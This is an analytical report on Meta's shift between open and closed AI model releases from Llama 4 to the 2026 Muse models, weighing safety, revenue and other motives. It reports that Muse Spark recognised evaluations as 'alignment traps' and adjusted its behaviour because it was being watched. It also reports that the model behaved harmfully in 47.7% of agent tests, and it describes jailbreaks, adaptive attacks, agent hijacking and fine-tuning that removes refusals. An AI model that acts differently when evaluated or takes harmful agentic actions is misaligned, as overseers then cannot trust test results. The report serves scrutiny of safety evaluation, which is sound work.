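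Meta's later answers to researchers at Stanford University suggest that it did consider the framework relevant. The researchers asked AI developers to fill in a form about their main models. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the assessed form for Llama 4, Meta answered the question about risk evaluations by quoting the framework's account of how leaders review the remaining risk. The researchers gave no credit for this answer because it described a process without its results, but they did give credit for publishing thresholds. They found no disclosure of whether outsiders had tested the model before release, or of how much its safety training had reduced the risks.

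Meta had published considerably more about Llama 3.1:

| | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A study of 62 people with its results, and 23 automated attacks | A conclusion without scores |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A study design and a finding of no significant uplift, without the number of teams | A mention of tests, without a finding |
| Version tested | Unmoderated or helpful-only in some hacking tests | Not stated |
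| Level under Meta's framework | No framework yet | Not published |

Llama 4 also had no long technical paper like the one on Llama 3. The OSAI Index, which compares how open AI models are, looked for one and found only a general introduction on Meta's website. Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 had serious gaps, but its papers were detailed enough for readers to find many of them. Readers can't tell whether the Llama 4 tests were better or worse.

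*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies using the Stanford form. Meta's score out of 100 fell 29 points from 2024, a drop of about half. Of the six companies the index has covered every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. The 2025 index used different questions and most companies did worse on it, so the drop exaggerates how much Meta changed. But OpenAI lost 14 points and Google only 6, so the new questions are unlikely to explain all of Meta's decline.

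### A disappointing launch

On the day of the release, The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) noted that Meta had reportedly delayed Llama 4 several times because it missed the company's targets on technical benchmarks. In the announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental" chat version of Maverick, not the one people could download. The released Maverick ranked 35th when Patel asked Zuckerberg about it. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model was not tuned that way.

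Meta labeled the high-scoring version as experimental, but the score was still misleading to developers, who would reasonably expect an announcement to describe the model they were about to download.

The poor reception had consequences inside Meta. Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) cites people who said that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, lost control of the AI division after the release. Reuters' *Meta deepens AI push with 'Superintelligence' lab, source says* (2025) said that summer's reorganisation followed the departure of senior staff and Llama 4's poor reception. Meta now had good reason to avoid a second disappointing release.

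### Did releasing Scout and Maverick break the condition?

Meta released both models in the most open form, with weights for the base models as well as the finished assistants, and put Llama 4 into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. But according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of public documents, the licence gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the models, except as users of products that contained them.

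Maverick was a large improvement on Meta's earlier models. According to its model card, it scored 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 43.4 on a coding test, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 49.0 and 27.7. But Meta described Maverick as about level in reasoning and coding with DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Maverick therefore showed little sign of a qualitative change from what people could already download.

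Scout and Maverick accept images, and Meta's framework had listed interpreting scientific images among the abilities relevant to biological weapons. Meta reported their scores on reading charts and documents but none on laboratory images. This was not a new kind of ability, since other models, including some of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, could already handle images. But Meta had identified interpreting scientific images as a warning sign only two months earlier, and it should have reported how well Scout and Maverick did.

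Meta had few mitigations that would last once people had the weights. It said it had filtered the training data, but the only purpose it gave in the model card was child safety. If Meta also removed material on biological weapons, it didn't say so. For ordinary uses, it tested Llama 4 together with an optional filter, Llama Guard 3. As with Llama 3.1, the case for release depended on the models not being very dangerous in the first place.

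Meta said it released Llama 4 because openness is "good for developers, good for Meta, and good for the world". It did not add a safety reason, though it had given one for Llama 3.1. The release was probably safe anyway, because models about as good were already public. Nothing indicates that Meta privately thought it was irresponsible, so the release did not break Zuckerberg's condition.

### What happened to Behemoth

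In April, Meta said it was not yet releasing Behemoth because it was still training the model. Training was probably at a late stage, since the announcement already described parts of post-training, including a decision to discard 95% of the example exchanges. Later that month, Zuckerberg told Patel that Behemoth was "coming up". He said Meta was still working out how an average developer could use such a large model, and suggested distilling it into smaller models.

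The first report of trouble came in mid-May, when the Wall Street Journal wrote that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth substantially, according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Meta had already delayed the model to June and now expected to release it in the autumn or later. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta did not comment, and Nusca noted that the company had never publicly committed to a date.

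On 30 June, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under the new Meta Superintelligence Labs and made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks later, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests after Meta announced the lab, according to Slashdot's summary in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. Two people with knowledge of the matter also told the newspaper that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model (OODA Loop, *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*).

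In response to that story, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, in an article that Business Ghana reprinted, that the company's position on open source was unchanged and that it would continue to release leading open models. The spokesperson did not address Behemoth, but added that Meta had not released everything it had developed in the past and expected to train both open and closed models.

Later in 2025, Notebookcheck reported that Meta had abandoned Behemoth after disappointing tests and started again under Wang's team. Meta appears never to have announced what became of the model. By August 2026, the list of models on Meta's *Llama 4* page covered Llama 3 through the new Muse models but did not include Behemoth.

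Meta's only explanation for withholding Behemoth, given in April 2025, was that the model was still in training. The claims that the model was weak and that testing had stopped all come from unnamed people.

### Why so large a model could disappoint

Those claims seem to conflict with Meta's announcement, which said that Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests of science and mathematics. But Meta had chosen the tests, and it claimed state-of-the-art results only among "non-reasoning models". Meta's competitors were already selling reasoning models, which do extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Behemoth could therefore have won Meta's published comparisons and still been well behind the best products available. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* reports that the Wall Street Journal's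 sources described engineers and researchers who feared that Behemoth's performance would not match Meta's public statements about it.

The same article summarises a technical explanation by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips. It gave several causes:

- **Attention.** A language model normally takes account of all the earlier text when it processes a token. To save memory, Meta divided the text into blocks and limited each token to its own block. If blocks were 1,000 tokens long, for example, token 1,001 would have no direct access to the thousand before it. SemiAnalysis thought this made it harder for Behemoth to follow an argument from one block to the next.
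- **Routing.** Meta changed the way it assigned tokens to experts partway through training, which disrupted what each expert had begun to specialise in.
- **Data.** Meta also switched during training from public collections of web text to text gathered by its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning the new text and removing duplicates.
- **Testing.** SemiAnalysis believed that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem with attention in time.

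Some of this is SemiAnalysis's own judgement, and Meta hasn't confirmed it. But the account is specific, and none of the causes it gives involves dangerous capabilities. The testing problem is still relevant to safety, because if Meta could not reliably measure how well its largest model followed a long argument, it may also have had trouble measuring how well the model could plan a long attack.

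Behemoth was also awkward to release because few outsiders could have run it. At one byte per weight, its two trillion weights take up about 2,000 gigabytes. The H100 processors Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so a user would need at least 25 just to load the model, while Maverick fits on a single machine with eight. Having so few users would have limited both Behemoth's misuse and the free improvements Zuckerberg hoped to get from other developers.

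Unnamed sources can have motives, and the new lab's leaders had a reason to belittle the model they had inherited, since its failure justified their appointment. But about six weeks before the lab existed, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling with Behemoth, so that motive can't explain all the reports. The reports also fit with Llama 4's earlier delays and Meta's silence. Meta very likely withheld Behemoth mainly because it wasn't good enough.

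### A weak model and the safety condition

No public evidence shows that Behemoth represented a qualitative change in ability, or that Meta thought releasing it openly would be irresponsible. Meta published the model's scores on general benchmarks but no results from tests of dangerous abilities. It also did not describe safeguards for an open release, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta could have mitigated any harm. If Meta withheld Behemoth only because its performance was disappointing, Zuckerberg's condition did not apply.

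Withholding Behemoth for weak performance neither applied Zuckerberg's condition nor broke it. He had not mentioned disappointing performance as a reason for withholding a model in 2024, but he had left Meta free to withhold models for other reasons. The decision does show that Meta's openness was never automatic, because Meta had presented Behemoth as part of an open family of models and Zuckerberg had told Patel it was on its way. If the reports are right, releasing it would have given competitors little they didn't already have. Researchers could still have learned from it, even if it was flawed, because few outsiders ever get to examine a model of that size.

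### Could Meta have found a danger and kept quiet?

None of the reports mentions a dangerous capability, but the reporters could have missed one. The 2025 framework restricted access to high-risk models, so many of the employees who talked to reporters might not have known if Behemoth had been rated high-risk. Meta had also not promised to publish its ratings of models it withheld. A dangerous capability was plausible at the time, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues note that several companies had said they needed mitigations to reduce biological risks enough for release. A model can also perform disappointingly as an assistant and still contain extensive knowledge of biology.

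Several facts count against the idea that Meta withheld Behemoth because it found the model dangerous. Meta had an incentive to reveal a danger, since it could have presented Behemoth as proof that its framework worked and avoided newspaper stories about a failed model. The timing doesn't fit well either. The delays began while engineers were trying to make Behemoth more capable, and the tests stopped when the management changed. A worrying result should have led to more testing, which was one of the responses the framework provided for. Meta also continued to offer Maverick, which it had trained with Behemoth's help. Maverick wouldn't have learned everything Behemoth could do, but if Meta had found Behemoth dangerous, it should at least have worried about Maverick.

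The best evidence that Meta secretly withheld Behemoth for safety reasons would be an internal document from the first half of 2025 that rated the model's risk as high or critical. Test results showing that a version without refusals gave people significant uplift would also help, as would records showing that Meta gave only the core research team access to the model because of the risk. An employee's account that someone had raised safety concerns would be weaker evidence unless it showed that those concerns affected the decision to withhold Behemoth, because people probably raise concerns about most large models.

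## Was the turn to closed models made for safety?

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who went on to run Meta Superintelligence Labs, the new lab that inherited Behemoth. According to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from competitors with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. They also hired Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT.

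Within weeks, the lab's leaders were discussing whether to replace Behemoth with a closed model, unnamed people told the New York Times in July. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted the story, wrote that nothing was settled and Meta seemed to be debating the question internally. TechCrunch reported in *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* that Zuckerberg would have to approve any change.

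Meta's spokesperson did not deny the discussions, but called the company's position on open source "unchanged" and spoke of "a mix of open and closed models". The reply was accurate, since Meta had never promised to open everything. But readers who knew Meta for Llama could easily have taken more reassurance from "unchanged" than the word justified.

In December 2025, CNBC reported, in an article reprinted by Newsio, that a new model code-named Avocado might be proprietary. It also reported that many employees had expected the model by the end of the year, but that it was now planned for early 2026. A spokesperson said there had been no meaningful changes in timing. The same week, Wagner and Griffin (2025) reported in *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech* that Avocado might be a closed model to which Meta could sell access, and that Wang advocated closed models. Both stories relied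 on unnamed sources.

### The launch of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, evidently the finished Avocado, on 8 April 2026. It put the model into the Meta AI app and website and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram and its other products within weeks. Only selected partners could use it through an API. Kahn observed that this made it even more proprietary than competitors' paid models, since most outside developers couldn't get access at any price. The model scored slightly below the best closed models on difficult science questions and above them on a hard test of health knowledge.

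In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta gave no reason for keeping the weights closed. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

The fullest account of Meta's thinking had come two days earlier from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said Meta planned to offer open versions eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. They also said some of its largest models would stay closed. Siegler was sceptical, writing that the account seemed to rely heavily on the word "eventually".

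Meta said it still reached more people than its competitors because it put AI into free services used around the world, Axios reported. This is a good argument about access to an assistant, but WhatsApp users cannot inspect or adapt the model, as people could with Llama. TechCrunch had warned in 2025 that closing Meta's models could hurt start-ups that depended on open ones, and could suggest that Meta's openness had been "a strategic play, not an ideological one". Zuckerberg had said much the same in 2024, when he told Patel that Meta would open a costly model as long as this helped Meta.

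Four explanations of the closed release are plausible, and each would lead one to expect different behaviour from Meta.

| If the main reason was | Meta should have |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Decided after testing the model, and identified a risk it could not mitigate in an open release |
| Revenue | Planned to sell access, and kept its most valuable models closed |
| Fear of copying | Closed even models it considered safe, and guarded their design as well as their weights |
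| A lab not yet ready | Treated the closure as temporary, and opened models once its new methods had settled |

### Selling access to the model

Wagner and Griffin's report is the most direct evidence that revenue was a motive. Four months before the closed release, their sources linked it to sales, and the reporters wrote that Zuckerberg was moving the company's focus to a model it could monetise. The sources were anonymous, and the reporters wrote only that the model "may" be closed, but it was. TechCrunch and The Next Web (2026) also linked closed models to Meta's need to earn back its investment, but this was their own analysis, and they cited no one at the company.

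Meta had costs to recover. CNBC reported that Meta expected capital spending of $70 billion to $72 billion in 2025. Its advertising business was growing by more than 20% a year, so it could afford this, but analysts at the bank KeyBanc wrote in November that investors had more questions about what the spending would return. Meta's shares rose 6% the day Muse Spark launched, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). The rise shows little about the closed weights, since investors may simply have been relieved to see a competitive model.

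The main difficulty for this commercial explanation is that Meta did not begin charging for access until July 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. It then offered Muse Spark as a cheaper alternative to other companies' models. "Our focus is on delivering strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost," Zuckerberg wrote that month (Fortune, 2026). In June, Semafor had doubted that Meta's AI strategy made sense, because the company lacked the kind of business customers that OpenAI and Anthropic had. But a poor strategy can still be commercially motivated, and three months is a short delay for a company that had never sold a model this way.

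The closed release also fits the commercial condition Zuckerberg set in 2024. He told Patel that opening a model would become "a trickier economic calculation" if the model became more of the product itself. Patel's hypothetical model cost $10 billion, and Meta had now spent more than that on its stake in Scale AI alone.

However, Llama had also powered the Meta AI assistant, and Meta had still published its weights. Meta's plan to charge outsiders for using Muse Spark was new. If Meta had published the weights, other companies could have offered the same model for little more than the cost of running it, and Meta would have had to compete with them on price. Zuckerberg's other worry, that Meta might give away a "crazy advantage", applied less because Muse Spark was no better overall than its competitors.

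### Rivals that built on Llama

CNBC's sources said some people at Meta were upset that R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, included parts of Llama's architecture. The sources said this reinforced the idea that Meta should overhaul its strategy. The Next Web made a similar argument, noting that DeepSeek had also built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama and on Alibaba's Qwen. Digitimes mentions an earlier case in which critics accused the start-up 01.AI of not fully disclosing its use of Llama.

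A competitor could have copied Llama's architecture without the weights, because Meta had described it in published papers. The smaller R1 models did need the weights, so withholding them would prevent that kind of copying. To protect the architecture, Meta would also have to publish less about how its models work.

In 2024 Zuckerberg presented outside development as an advantage because he expected Meta to benefit from other people's improvements. Meta was still benefiting from other companies' openness in 2025, when, according to Wagner and Griffin's sources, it was training Avocado partly by distillation from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, all open-weight models. This makes any complaint about DeepSeek look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the fear was insincere, since a company that learns from its competitors' models knows how useful its own could be to them.

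The evidence that this fear affected the decision is weak. CNBC's sources described how some employees felt but did not say that those employees had made the decision. If copying had been the main concern, Meta should also have been reluctant to promise open versions, since rivals could build on those too. The fear fits better with Meta's reported wish to withhold some parts of the open versions and keep its largest models closed. Axios noted that Alibaba had recently made a similar choice with its most powerful Qwen models.

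### A lab that was still rebuilding

After Llama 4, Meta had good reason to avoid publishing anything it might regret. CNBC's sources called that release a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of direction. In its launch post for Muse Spark, Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training process and could now match the ability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It described the new model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", with larger models to follow. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Muse Spark was weak at coding and agentic work and that Meta presented it as a way to validate the new design.

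This explanation accounts for some things that revenue doesn't. Meta restricted its API to selected partners, whereas a company that mainly wanted sales would have tried to open it to paying customers on the first day. Meta also said it hoped to open-source future versions, and four months later it released the small Muse Glimmer models, as Nolan reported.

But the lab's unreadiness explains only a delay. It doesn't explain why Wang favoured closed models in general, or why Meta planned to keep its largest ones closed even after the new methods had been shown to work. Meta was also confident enough in Muse Spark to offer it to a very large number of users. Nobody at Meta publicly gave unreadiness as the reason, so the case for it rests on circumstantial evidence and on Meta's promises about later models.

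### What Meta's safety tests found

The best evidence on dangerous capability is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Meta had already referred readers to such a report at the launch 20 days earlier, so this may be a revised version. It gives these ratings under the framework that Meta published on the day of the launch:

| Risk | Before mitigations | Final rating |
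|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower |
| Hacking | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. This was well above the expert baseline and Llama 4 Maverick's 26.1%. Muse Spark also scored above 90% on designing DNA fragments and on programming a laboratory robot to assemble them.

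Meta worked with a company called Faculty on a more direct test. They identified 44 tasks that might otherwise stop an attacker, such as making a chemical agent or planning an attack without being noticed, and had experts write a marking scheme for each. Meta counted an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned half the available points. To get answers at all, the testers used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and had to jailbreak even that. They compared it with several open-weight models they did not name:

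| Tasks with possibly enabling answers | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The models had no internet access or other tools, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them. Meta used the best open-weight model to mark all the answers, including that model's own, which may have inflated its score in the comparison. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and some of Muse Spark's answers, and agreed that Muse Spark could lower barriers for attackers if Meta did not mitigate the risk.

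Meta isn't consistent about how strong this evidence was. In most of the report, it says it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack, but in the passage on governance it says the model demonstrated the ability to do so. The more cautious wording fits the tests better, since nobody measured whether people with Muse Spark got further than people without it.

Meta then had to bring the risk down to moderate. With its safeguards in place, the Meta AI assistant refused 98% of the 501 dangerous requests in BioTIER and at least 92% under each of five standard attacks, far above the framework's example thresholds of 80% and 40%. But the attacks followed fixed templates, and Meta postponed testing with attackers who adapt to the model's answers. In a separate test of general harmful requests, such attackers succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared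 with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also said it had ways to deter persistent misuse and watch for suspicious patterns over time, but it withheld the details.

### Hacking and loss of control

The hacking results were more reassuring. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set, on a single attempt and 79% within ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% on a single attempt. Muse Spark's 79% exceeded the 75% threshold at which Meta's framework requires harder tests, some of which the security company Irregular ran independently. The model solved 19 of Irregular's 27 isolated tasks but completed none of ten attacks that required moving between several machines, with 20 attempts at each. Meta based its rating on these abilities alone, without counting refusals, and the evidence supports that rating.

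Meta's rating for loss of control is harder to assess. Muse Spark did poorly at long research tasks, and it struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main job worse. But on a test of AI agents, it behaved harmfully 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework's example limit was 50%. Meta published that limit on launch day, so it presumably already knew roughly how its model would score.

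Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model described some situations as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Meta investigated and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. It decided that this was "not a blocking concern for release", while admitting that a sufficiently sophisticated model could underperform without being caught. That decision was defensible for a product Meta could withdraw, but the same uncertainty would be a stronger objection to publishing weights.

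### Could Meta have published these weights?

Meta does not give risk as a reason for keeping the weights closed anywhere in the report. It says it did not test malicious fine-tuning because "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". Meta therefore assumed a closed release when it ran the tests, and the report contains no decision about whether an open release would have been responsible. Meta describes protecting the weights from theft and tampering, but any company would protect such a valuable file.

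Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help well-resourced groups develop new biological weapons. It thought the risk might be similar to those it had tested, but it considered the question less relevant to a model without an API. The launch post, however, had offered a private API to selected partners. If Meta had released the weights, such groups could have connected the model to any tools they liked.

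Even so, the report gives enough evidence to show that Meta's own rules would have stopped an open release in April. The model was high-risk before mitigation, and most of the mitigations depended on Meta running it. The 98% refusal rate is for Meta AI with its filters, and Meta gives no BioTIER figure for the model alone. Outside testers also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch. Neither the filters nor these fixes would have protected the model once its weights were public.

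Filtering the training data would have lasted longer, and Meta says in the launch post that it did some filtering. But the version without safety training, which presumably learned from the same filtered data, was still capable enough to get the high rating. Meta would have needed a much more thorough filter, or new evidence that the risk was lower than it thought.

By this reasoning, Muse Spark had a risk that Meta could not mitigate in an open release, which was Zuckerberg's test in 2024. Whether it also showed a "qualitative change" depends on which models it is compared with. It was far better at virology than any Llama model. But Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, scored 41.6% on the virology test, and the best open-weight model in the test of attackers' obstacles did about as well as Muse Spark. Someone who cared only about marginal risk could reasonably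 have argued for publishing the weights. Meta's April framework rules out that argument, because under it Meta excludes other general-purpose AI models when judging whether an outcome is new.

### Did the danger come first?

Meta had grounds to withhold the weights, but the dates suggest that it was already leaning towards a closed model for other reasons. Wang and his colleagues discussed a closed model in July 2025, about when the lab began rebuilding its pre-training, so they could not yet have tested Muse Spark. None of the reports from July or December mentions a dangerous capability. By the time Meta rated the finished model, its leaders had been considering a closed release for months.

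Some evidence suggests that safety played a part. Zuckerberg wrote publicly in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Axios' sources mentioned a safety check before any open release. Meta may also have left the final decision until it had seen the results. But Zuckerberg was writing about future models in general, and Axios' sources were describing a requirement for later open versions. They also said Meta wanted to keep parts of the models proprietary.

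If the tests had found only a moderate risk, Meta would probably still have launched Muse Spark as a closed model, since it had a new lab to establish and was reportedly planning to sell access. If Meta had had no commercial reason to withhold the weights, the high rating should have stopped it from publishing them. Either reason could have been enough by itself, but the commercial one appears earlier and in more of the reporting.

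Meta's silence also counts slightly against safety as the main reason. It could have said that it was withholding Muse Spark because an open release would be irresponsible, and cited its own high rating as proof that it took the risk seriously. Instead it told the public that the model fell within "safe margins" given how Meta was deploying it. It may have avoided the stronger statement to keep from making it harder to open later models, as it hoped to do. Without such a statement or an internal record of the decision, the closed release is consistent with Zuckerberg's safety condition but doesn't show that Meta applied it.

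## On what grounds did Meta return to open weights in 2026?

Meta's April 2026 rules would not have allowed it to publish the weights of the first Muse Spark. Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version and said the model had met the company's thresholds for release. Meta had already released a much smaller model, and gave more detail about that model's safety.

### A model for home computers

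Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, was Meta's first open-weight language model in more than a year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), its 30 billion weights would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta compressed the model to under 20 by storing each weight in four bits. It therefore runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the restrictions that OSI had objected to in Llama's licence.

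Meta trained Glimmer on output from its closed Muse Spark models, so Glimmer could have acquired some of their knowledge of biology. Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, compares Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger Chinese one.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
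| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |

A model that fits on a home computer was now much better at practical virology than Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 26.1% and has 13 times as many weights. But people could already download Kimi K3, which was even better, and these scores don't suggest a new kind of ability.

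Meta rated Glimmer moderate or lower in all three of its risk areas. For chemical and biological weapons, it relied on these tests and on the same set of obstacles facing attackers that it had used for Muse Spark. It inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control, reasoning that Glimmer was weaker than the first Muse Spark, which it had given the same ratings.

Meta reasoned partly from marginal risk. It thought Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release" because larger open models were more capable. Meta's April framework excludes other general-purpose AI from the comparison used to assess marginal risk. But Glimmer was too weak to count as "Frontier AI" under the framework, so Meta didn't have to rate it, but did so "as a matter of prudence".

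The more serious omission is that Meta reports no test of a retrained Glimmer. For its methods, Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which left out malicious fine-tuning because users wouldn't have Muse Spark's weights. Users do have Glimmer's weights, and Meta offers the uncompressed version specifically for fine-tuning and research. The release was probably safe anyway, given what Kimi K3 could do. Still, retraining a model this small would have cost little, and Meta had already promised to release a much larger one.

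Glimmer also has more ordinary weaknesses. Meta built it to work as an agent that uses other software, and in one of Meta's tests, attempts to hijack it succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. Meta recommends that developers add their own safeguards, as it did with Llama.

### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) noted that the company did not commit to publishing the weights until five days later. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised to do so within a few weeks, but it took just over nine. It released the open version, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, 71 days after the closed one and six months after the first Muse Spark.

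This early promise is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg told The Verge in 2024, that Meta couldn't decide to open-source a model until the model had finished training and gone through all of Meta's safety processes. Muse Spark 1.2 was a finished product by August, but the open version still needed its own safety training and evaluation. Perhaps Meta had already done much of that work, or would have cancelled the release if the results had been bad. The release may have been delayed because the safety work took longer than expected, or for other reasons.

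Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can handle up to a million tokens at once. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) describes it as Muse Spark 1.2 with further safety training, meant to keep it safe without the protections around Meta's own services.

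By October, Meta had stronger models but kept them closed. It released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as Meta's most powerful model yet, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open the weights. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that was also closed, without giving performance figures, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

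Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology. This is closer to a safety reason than anything Meta said when it launched the first Muse Spark. But "security" could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's technology from competitors, and Wang was describing a general practice, not a test result for Muse Wonder.

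The open model may be closer to the closed ones than it looks from the version numbers. Meta engineers write in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, the September model. If so, Meta improved the September model mainly through later training, and what both models learned in pre-training is now available to download. Outsiders would still need good data and a lot of computing power to reproduce the later training.

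Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open for free and build it into their own software. But under the new Muse Model License, a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Zuckerberg told Patel that the old 700-million-user limit was meant to make companies that resell Meta's models negotiate with it, and the new revenue threshold does the same. The licence also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and it prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Those prohibitions would fail OSI's test for open source, as Llama's did.

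### What Meta said about safety

In its announcement, Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open more safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations." It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met its framework's thresholds for release.

The extra training addresses a weakness, because much of the first Muse Spark's protection came from filters that people can leave out when they run a downloaded model. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open well, it will be harder for casual users to misuse.

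In the post about the extra safety training, Meta's engineers also announce that TorchTitan, a program for training large models, supports Muse Spark Open from the first day. Developers can use it to fine-tune the model on examples or by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the answers a developer wants. Such tools make open weights useful to researchers and businesses, but someone with enough hardware could also use them to reward the model for answering dangerous requests.

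Meta's announcement contains no risk level, refusal rate or score from a test of dangerous knowledge, and doesn't mention retraining. Meta directed readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Its earlier *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on a closed version, is more than 110 pages long. Outsiders need to see such a report before Meta releases open weights, while it can still act on any mistake they find.

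To judge the release, readers need to know how much the model can help with biological weapons when it doesn't refuse, and how much more it can help after someone trains it on dangerous material. They also need to know how much money and data the testers assumed an attacker would have, and whether any safeguard survived. Meta promised in its April framework to test models this way before publishing their weights, so if it kept that promise, it has most of these figures.

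### Why could Meta release in October what it couldn't in April?

Meta probably can't justify releasing Muse Spark Open on the grounds that it is less dangerous than the first Muse Spark. The first version was weak at coding, while Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and long tasks. Better coding usually makes a model more useful to hackers, so Meta could not safely apply the first model's April hacking rating to the new one.

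Meta could have limited the model's knowledge of biology by filtering its training data much more thoroughly than it did for the first Muse Spark. That would have been Meta's best argument for open release, but in the announcement Meta mentions only safety training added afterwards.

The safeguards probably improved, but under the April rules Meta had to assume that attackers could retrain the model. If Muse Spark Open was still high-risk without its refusals, better refusals shouldn't have lowered it to moderate risk.

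Meta could also have reached a lower rating by testing more thoroughly. Its April tests had not measured whether people got further with the first Muse Spark than without it, and a large, careful study might have shown that they didn't. Meta could then have released a similar model without lowering its standard.

The standard may have changed too. Meta cited its Advanced AI Scaling Framework in Glimmer's card in August, but in October it judged Muse Spark Open by the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It seems to have adopted the new name between promising the weights and releasing them. That could be a coincidence, and a new name doesn't necessarily mean weaker thresholds. But the release would have been much easier to approve if Meta had started comparing its models with other companies' open ones, because by August Kimi K3's virology score was within two percentage points of the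 first Muse Spark's.

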